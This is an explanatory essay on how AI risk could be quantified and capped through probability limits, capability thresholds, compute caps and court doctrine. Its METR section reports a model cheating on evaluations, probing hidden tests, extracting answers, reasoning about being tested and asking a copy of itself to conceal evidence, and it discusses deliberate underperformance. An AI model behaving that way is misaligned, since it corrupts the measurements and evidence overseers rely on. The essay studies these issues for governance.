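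AI developers know the most about their models and can pay for better evidence. The case for placing the burden of proof on them is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible, as with a model that anyone can download. But good evidence should be able to meet that burden, or the limit is effectively a ban. Weaker evidence should be enough to justify modest precautions. The Bloomberg editorial makes light of extinction but still calls for companies to disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially and submit to outside audits.

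Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. A high estimate might oblige a company to run deeper tests with outsiders, or to notify a regulator who could veto the release. This suits the quality of the evidence, but if a high estimate didn't require any action, a company could easily note it and carry on. One way to prevent that is to have a high estimate stop a release until the developer produces better evidence. A low estimate would never be enough for approval, and the developer would also have to pass tests of what the model can do.

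## Capability limits

Companies and legislators have mostly based their rules on capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do but not its yearly probability of contributing to a million deaths. Each threshold is still a proxy for a probability. A company that promises stronger safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen assumes that the risk is tolerable below that point and intolerable above it, usually without saying how large it thinks the risk is.

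### From a probability to a test score

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies work out this assumption in three steps. First, a regulator or company sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model that links the AI model's abilities to the harm. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. After that, testers only have to measure the ability.

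As an example with invented figures, suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 5 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 10,000 people. Analysts think that 20 groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and that one in ten of those that succeed would kill that many people. Without AI, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the weapon, so the yearly probability of such an attack is about 20 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 2 in 10,000. Experts then estimate how much better the groups would do with a model that can solve a given share of the problems in a laboratory test.

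| Model's score on the test | Chance that a group makes the weapon | Yearly probability of the attack | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | – |
| 30% | 1.5 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 70% | 3.5 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 10 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 |

The capability threshold is a score of 70%, where the added risk reaches the limit. A developer whose model scores 90% could still release it with good enough safeguards. If the safeguards stopped four in five groups from getting any help, the added risk would fall from 18 to 3.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit.

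The 70% threshold depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal, such as how many groups are trying. If 60 groups were trying instead of 20, the added risk would triple at every score, and a model would exceed the limit at a score somewhere between 30% and 50%. Intelligence agencies might notice such a change, but a company probably wouldn't. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts in Oxford, suggests that government institutes should supply this kind of information while companies test their models. Somebody would also have to recalculate the threshold regularly, because the right threshold for one year may be too high or too low for the next.

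Deriving thresholds this way is useful even if the numbers are rough. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept far more risk in one field than in the other without noticing. A shared limit, stated in deaths or dollars, would expose the difference. They also found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or face good defences.

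No company appears to have published a threshold that it derived in this way. SaferAI's study of nine kinds of cyberattack probably comes closest, because it linked scores in cybersecurity exercises to estimates of risk. But SaferAI had no risk threshold to compare those estimates with, so it could not determine which score was too high. Nobody has yet used the proposed method of setting thresholds with Bayesian networks either. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the field in 2026 and found that most thresholds still described abilities, or relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody can enforce consistently.

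Researchers don't entirely agree on how much weight capability thresholds deserve. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on them for now. The Oxford memo recommends numerical estimates of harm where analysts can make them, a graded set of scenarios where they can't, and capability thresholds only where neither works. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement may be mostly about timing, with one paper describing what a company can do today and the other what it should aim for.

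The memo suggests starting with cyberattacks, for two good reasons that don't apply to pandemics. AI-assisted attackers will breach weak systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should give warning of larger ones. Companies and governments also already report many incidents.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Most current rules go back to the thresholds that sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set for risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under that condition, a company whose model crosses a threshold may add safeguards and carry on.

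The European Union has gone furthest in turning the promise into law. Developers of the most capable models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

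Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to set risk tiers for each major danger. The tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities". They "may additionally incorporate" other measures, including estimates of risk. Making risk estimates an optional addition to capability tiers nearly reverses the Oxford memo's order. At least one tier must be one that "has not been reached by the model", so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add another, and no tier is automatically an upper limit.

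The company must then explain and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It decides what "acceptable" means, but it may develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and repeat the assessment.

The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may express the result in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The code's example of a numerical format is "X-Y%" combined with "X-Y EUR damage", with no limits on the values of X and Y. Companies must also show that their overall risk is acceptable, as well as each separate risk. This is hard to do with ratings expressed in words, because they can't be added together.

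Every decision must include a safety margin that accounts for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples include tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, models that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. In the biological example, a company that had found its tests understated final scores by up to 10 percentage points might act at 60% instead of 70%.

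The testing organisation METR has written a template for companies. It lists the probability of harm among the factors they should weigh, but its sample tier for cyberattacks describes only what a model can do by itself and at what level of sophistication. A company could copy that tier and meet the code's formal requirements without writing down any probability.

American state laws define the harm more precisely. California's law, known as SB 53, uses the term "catastrophic risk" for a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the text in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

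- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model that helped a hundred poisoners kill one person each would fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough. An explosion that seriously injured 51 people and an epidemic that killed a million would both fall inside it, and the law doesn't distinguish between them as the sloping line of an F–N curve would. The only reference to likelihood is the word "material", and perhaps "foreseeable". One lawyer could argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is material because it amounts to 100 expected deaths, while another could argue that it isn't because there is a 99.99% chance it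 won't happen.

The law doesn't set a capability threshold either. It requires the largest developers, as defined by compute and revenue, to publish a framework describing their own thresholds and to comply with it. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which they weren't in Seoul, and the law also prohibits materially false claims about the danger. But a company can change its thresholds as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

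New York legislators first passed a stricter bill in 2025, which would have stopped companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Legislators have since repealed that text and replaced it with an article focused on transparency, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or injuries, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends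 the RAISE Act*, and enforcement begins in January 2027.

"Unreasonable risk" would have given a court a standard for judging the company's decision, even though it was not a number. Under the California model, a court can do little more than check whether the company did what it said it would do.

### What companies do when a model crosses the line

So far, crossing a threshold has usually led to restrictions rather than a halt. OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but below High for AI self-improvement. It released them with safeguards it considered sufficient.

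On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

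The threshold clearly had an effect, since OpenAI interrupted its own work before it was sure that the model had crossed it. But the "Critical" designation did not mean that the model would stay in the laboratory. Whether the outcome was safe depends on how well the refusals work, which the designation does not measure.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend as much on how the company words the threshold as on what the model can do. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 found that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel chemical and biological weapons. These findings are compatible because significant help with a known weapon is different from help with a new one. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and interpreted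 the result, and a small change in any of the three could have reversed its judgment.

Elon Musk's company xAI has set numerical limits on how a model behaves, but not on what it is able to do. Its August 2025 framework allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, such as requests for help with weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases when tested under pressure to lie. Limits like these are easy to check, but they are not very demanding. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the second test, and if a model answers 5% of forbidden requests at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

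The numerical limits may not be binding. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that xAI's framework doesn't explicitly define how the company makes deployment decisions, and that it allows for the expected benefits to "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A bad benchmark result may therefore not prevent deployment. The Institute could not find a published safety framework for three of the other companies in the same comparison.

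### One model, three scores

A capability threshold only works if testers can measure the capability, and this has become harder. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person ten hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and got three very different results.

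The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions to find out what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
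| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks give reliable results |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the highest amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of work. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

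If a law had forbidden the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's standard method and failed under the other two. The law would have to specify how to score cheating, which legislators writing it a few years ago are unlikely to have considered. It would also have to specify whether the limit applied to the best estimate or to the top of the interval, which is exactly 40 hours even under the standard method. The EU code's safety margin wouldn't easily solve these problems, because it would have to be a factor of about 24 to cover the gap between the lowest and highest figures.

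The right way to score cheating depends on what the limit is for. If legislators worry about AI systems doing research without people, a stolen answer shouldn't count as a success, since a real research problem has no answer to steal. If they worry about hacking, breaking into the test environment should count, because it demonstrates the skill they want to limit. Always scoring cheating as failure would also make a model look less capable the more it cheats, so a developer close to the limit would have a reason not to train its model to be honest. Regulators might do better to treat a model that cheats a lot as over the limit until someone can show otherwise.

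METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and a company challenging a ban in court, or a citizen challenging a permit, would find plenty to dispute in it.

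OpenAI also had a good deal of control over the evaluation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

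METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, because this suggests that the company would notice worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to hide it. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about being tested, and in one of OpenAI's incidents it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also do badly on purpose. For similar reasons, Caputo and colleagues treat test results as lower bounds on capability, since a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested.

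### Compared with what?

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not determine how much risk the model adds, because that also depends on which other models are available. This matters if a limit covers only marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes.

In the earlier biological example, the yearly probability of the attack is 2 in 10,000 without AI. It rises to 7 in 10,000 when one company releases a model that scores 70%. A second company then releases an equally able model. This model also adds 5 in 10,000 relative to a world without AI, but it adds almost nothing relative to the world as it is, because attackers can already use the first model. If the first company had expected the second release, it could also have claimed that its model added almost nothing, even though the risk has more than tripled.

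The claim is partly true, because stopping the second release would protect hardly anyone while the first model remained available. But how long the first model remains available depends on how the company released it. A regulator can have it withdrawn or given better safeguards if people use it through the company's servers, but not once people have downloaded copies. It would therefore make sense to include only downloadable models in the baseline.

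The EU code does something like this in its rules on model theft. A company doesn't have to meet the code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means that one careless release can lower the security standard for everybody else.

California chose a fixed baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company can therefore defend its model by citing a textbook or a website, but not a competitor's model. This prevents companies from justifying their models by citing one another's, at least for information, though the baseline will become harder to observe as attackers adopt AI.

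Competition can also change what a company does after its model crosses a threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones get ahead. This argument is serious and might be correct for a single company, but in a close race every company could use it, because none has a clear lead.

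A capability threshold applies to one model at a time, so it does not by itself limit the total risk from all models. Ten companies could each release a model just below the threshold, and the public would bear the combined risk. Caputo and colleagues want companies to report their risks in a standard form so that governments can see the total.

### Prohibitions that stay put

One way to avoid a moving baseline is to forbid some things outright. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed "intolerable risk" thresholds for AI. Jackson and colleagues, three of whom have worked at the centre, compare the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. The governments that joined those treaties banned the weapons instead of agreeing on a tolerable number. A campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines has asked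 for similar AI limits that everyone can verify.

A fixed prohibition is attractive because a company can't argue that its competitor has already crossed the line or that the expected profits outweigh the danger, and because nobody has to estimate a probability. Touzet and colleagues recommend ruling out a few events absolutely and using numerical estimates for the rest, as aviation regulators do.

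The comparison with weapons is weaker than it looks, because a landmine has essentially one use, while an AI model that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans substances such as chlorine according to purpose, so a factory may make chlorine to purify water but not for use as a weapon. Once an AI model is on the market, however, its purpose changes with every user, and a ban on the ability would also prevent its use for vaccines.

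Biologists have tried a middle course. In 2004 an American expert committee, in what became known as the Fink report, named seven kinds of experiment that should get a special review instead of a ban, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread more easily. Jackson and colleagues regard the rules that grew out of this as the most mature attempt in the life sciences to govern dangerous capabilities by thresholds. The approach still left much room for argument, as the later dispute over bird flu showed.

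For AI, a prohibition on an ability would face METR's problem with higher stakes. A wrong judgment about whether a model has the ability would either keep a useful model off the market altogether or allow one with an ability that the government had called intolerable. A prohibition on an activity is easier to enforce. If companies may not give their most capable models unmonitored access to the internet, an inspector can find out whether a company has done so without first measuring how much harm the model could do.

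## Compute thresholds and caps

A government could also forbid training a model with more than a stated amount of computation, and an inspector could check for this without testing what the model can do. Computation is also the closest thing in AI to a tonne of CO2. Companies can measure it, forecast it and add it up, and governments could divide an allowance of it among countries or developers. So far, governments have used it in law only to decide which developers have extra duties. Caps have only been proposed, and the two best-developed proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

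### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, by running it on text and correcting its errors. For many large language models, a short formula gives the approximate number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

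An inspector can get the same figure from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them running for three weeks at half that speed also do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both formulas come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which allow an error of up to 30% in a developer's estimate. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. This error is small compared with the hundredfold disagreements about risk. Because developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts,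 when there is no model yet whose abilities could be tested.

Deciding which operations to include is harder. The Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's abilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples with AI and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. But it may leave out safety tests, and research that taught its staff how to train models more efficiently. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a large one's answers. Similarly, a country that imports its steel leaves the steelworks' emissions out of its national inventory.

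### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The amendments of July 2026 did not delay these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

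The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached the threshold or will reach it. Under Article 52 of the Act, it may argue that its model is an exception because it presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Under the guidelines, safeguards aren't grounds for an exception. That seems right, because somebody still has to check that the safeguards work.

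A model below the threshold isn't necessarily exempt, because the Commission can designate it on other grounds. The Commission must also change the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and can do so without a new act of Parliament. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a legal news service, that many models were probably above the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach the frontier with less computation. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability tests. The threshold is still 10²⁵ in the version of *Article 51* that the Commission published after the July 2026 amendments.

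Defining the category by comparison with the most advanced models creates a further difficulty, because those models keep improving. A developer that trains a model in 2028 as capable as the best models of 2026 could argue that the model falls outside the category. Unless defences had improved since 2026, it could do as much harm as those earlier models.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As Koessler and colleagues describe, companies had to notify the government before developing a model above it, report who held the trained parameters and how these were protected, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, presumably because a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January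 2025.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now also use 10²⁶ FLOP. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, and requires a published safety framework only from developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A company may still train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP under any of these laws if it carries out the duties that apply above the threshold. The laws therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

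### Two proposals for a cap

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they propose limiting compute because they want to stop a dangerous model from existing at all, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

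The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴, so someone using a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could break the ban only very slowly.

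Many existing models exceed this cap. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. EU rules on modifying models are far looser. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit.

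The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considered safe, even if they exceeded the cap. The director could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a tighter cap, even if the first one turned out to be too high.

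In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives much higher limits as an example, 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a finished system. The second limit equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, and training on that much hardware would reach the first limit in 116 days. Under his proposal, the American government would begin by asking companies based in the United States, doing business there or using chips made there to stop any run that might exceed the training limit. Aguirre accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible, but thinks the limits would probably prevent runaway superintelligence.

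| Training computation | Rule or proposal | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, for further training of existing models | Ban |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, for new models | Ban, with possible exemptions |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with extra duties |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Duties, some of which also depend on revenue |
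| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's example | Ban |

Under the MIRI draft, training any model that the EU presumes to have high-impact capabilities would be illegal without an exemption. The thousandfold gap between the two caps reflects both different views of how much caution is necessary and a lack of knowledge. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

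### Why a FLOP is not a tonne

Both proposals limit the size of each model rather than the world's total computation, so neither is really a budget. This makes sense because the abilities of separate models don't add up the way emissions do. Ten countries that each emit a gigatonne of CO2 cause the same warming as one country that emits ten, but a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can probably do things that none of ten models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each can.

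The effect of a given amount of computation also depends on its purpose, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect whether it comes from a car or a cement works. A developer can use 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a language model that explains virology, but the Commission gives chess, weather forecasting and speech transcription as examples of uses that can take the same amount without producing a general-purpose model.

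Most importantly, the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. The conversion factor from CO2 to warming is uncertain, but it doesn't rise from year to year because somebody has invented a better tonne. If a developer needs g times less computation each year to reach the same ability, a safety margin of m lasts for

t = log m ÷ log g

years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and a government sets the cap at 10²⁴, for a tenfold margin. How long that lasts depends on which estimate of g is right. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of how well language models predict text. Ho and a later group of co-authors put it at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using scores on many different tests. Aaron Scher himself argued on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 that it might be 60 for developers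 catching up with an ability that others have already achieved.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Estimate | A tenfold margin lasts | A thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and others, 2024 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | Scher, December 2025 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The highest rate matters most for dangers that existing models already pose, because imitators can learn from published methods and the leading models' answers. A cap meant to prevent something nobody has built yet depends more on the lower rates. All three rates come from a period without a cap, and progress might be slower if researchers couldn't try their ideas in very large training runs. But averages hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor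 of about 7 on its own, according to the 2024 study. A similar invention would immediately reduce a tenfold margin to about 1.4.

Even within one company, more training computation doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which follows the initial training run on huge amounts of text. A cap set between the two amounts would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Even one such exception is a problem for a legal limit, though GPT-5 may prove to be the only one, since Epoch expected the next generation to use more computation again.

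The EU's count and the caps include post-training, but the computation a model uses while answering does not count as training. Since OpenAI's first "reasoning" models in 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model work longer on each problem, and a customer can also run many copies at once. Two users can therefore get very different performance from the same model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty relies on dangerous abilities continuing to require large training runs. They also warn that if someone has already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive controls on its use.

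### Keeping a cap effective

Lowering the cap on a schedule could offset rising efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to about 3 × 10²³ after one year, and to 10²² after a little more than four. 16 H100s could reach that last cap in a week. To keep the same protection, inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, down to a single H100 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

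Legislators also have to predict the rate correctly when they set the schedule. If they assume that efficiency triples each year and it grows sixfold, the cap falls behind by a factor of two every year, and a tenfold margin is gone in about 3.3 years. They could instead limit "effective compute", which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists among the alternatives to a raw count. This measure adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, so a run that used a method three times as efficient would count three times as much. But the regulator would have to measure those improvements, and companies keep many of their methods secret.

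MIRI proposes to slow efficiency gains by banning research that would make general AI models more capable. Its draft depends on this ban because the cap would otherwise become too loose within a few years. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but hope that this one could be fairly narrow. They think verification would be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The ban would still be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a better training method may fit on a few pages, whereas inspectors can find a building full of hardware from its electricity use. A government that adopted only the cap would avoid intruding on research but would have to lower it repeatedly.

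To counter evasion, Aguirre would count nearly all the computation behind a model. His definition of training compute traces each input back through any AI systems that helped produce it, until it reaches a significant human contribution. Suppose a parent model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a small model distilled from it took 2 × 10²⁴. For the small model, the EU would count the 2 × 10²⁴ plus the computation the parent used to generate any private answers for its training, while Aguirre would count at least 5.2 × 10²⁵. His rule closes a large loophole, and his limit on running speed covers some of the computation that a training cap misses.

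Tracing everything back would be difficult in practice. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI systems, and the Commission excludes publicly accessible AI-generated data partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. If ten small models learn from the same parent, Aguirre's method counts the parent's training ten times. That is reasonable for judging each model against a cap, but it makes the totals useless for dividing a world budget among countries. The speed limit would also require regulators to decide what counts as one system. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated through message boards, and a regulator could treat such a group as one system or many. Even a perfect count would not account for efficiency, because a developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

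Combining computation with capability tests deals with that problem more directly. A regulator can use forecasts of computation to choose which training runs to watch before they start, then use tests to check whether a model has become dangerous sooner than its size suggested. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could similarly request copies of a model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Evaluations of models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP would also show how much a given amount of computation can now achieve, so the technical body could move the thresholds. The cap would then be based on a regularly measured conversion factor between computation and capability, much as climate scientists re-estimate theirs.

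Such tests would have the weaknesses that METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they would come late. If a test showed that 10²³ FLOP was now enough to produce a dangerous model, at least one such model would already exist, and other developers might have unknowingly trained their own. A regulator would therefore need to set the cap well below the last level found to be safe. If efficiency rose sixfold each year and the cap were reviewed yearly, the cap could be at most a sixth of that level to last until the next review, and it would need to be lower to allow for errors in the tests or another invention like the transformer.

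## Whether a human rights court could demand a number for AI

A human rights court that followed the Strasbourg climate judgment against Switzerland would ask whether the government had quantified the danger at all. No court is known to have asked this about AI. The court would leave politicians to decide how large the number should be and whether it should be a probability, a capability limit or a compute cap. The judgment's text and older decisions on dangerous technology give fairly good support to a duty to estimate the risk. They give much less support to a maximum probability, because the Strasbourg judges took their climate aim from promises that states had already made, and states have promised nothing comparable about AI.

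### What the Swiss duty rested on

In paragraph 546, the European Court of Human Rights based the duty to regulate emissions on the commitments in the United Nations climate treaties and on the IPCC's evidence. The Court acknowledged that it has no power to enforce other treaties, but it can read the Convention in light of a consensus that states have joined voluntarily. But it thought the Paris temperature goals could not settle whether a country was doing enough, because each country has to work out its own path to carbon neutrality. A national figure makes that judgment possible by connecting the global aim to what one government allows.

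With the arguments in paragraphs 569 to 571, the duty had four supports: an aim states had accepted, a scientific body with a global figure, a workable but disputed way to divide that figure, and precedents in German and EU law. The judges didn't say all four were necessary, but without an accepted aim, it is hard to say what the number is supposed to achieve.

### How a German court used an uncertain budget

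In the German case, *Neubauer*, the court used a carbon budget it didn't fully trust. Several groups of complainants, many of them young, had challenged Germany's Federal Climate Change Act. The government's environmental advisers had calculated the budget by taking the IPCC's global figures and giving Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population. That left 6.7 Gt of CO2 from 2020 onwards for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75 °C. The Act allowed Germany to emit a little over 6 Gt by 2030, leaving less than 1 Gt for all later years.

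The uncertainties were large, and the government considered them too large for anyone to draw conclusions from the figures. The IPCC's budget for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5 °C was 420 Gt from 2018. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could change it by 400 Gt in either direction, and uncertainty about past warming by another 250 Gt.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, agreed that the 6.7 Gt could not serve as an exact benchmark, and it did not find that the Act allowed too much by 2030. But it wouldn't let the legislature ignore the figure. The judges reasoned that the true budget could just as easily be smaller as larger. Where the damage may be irreversible, legislators must consider even mere indications of danger, if they are sufficiently reliable.

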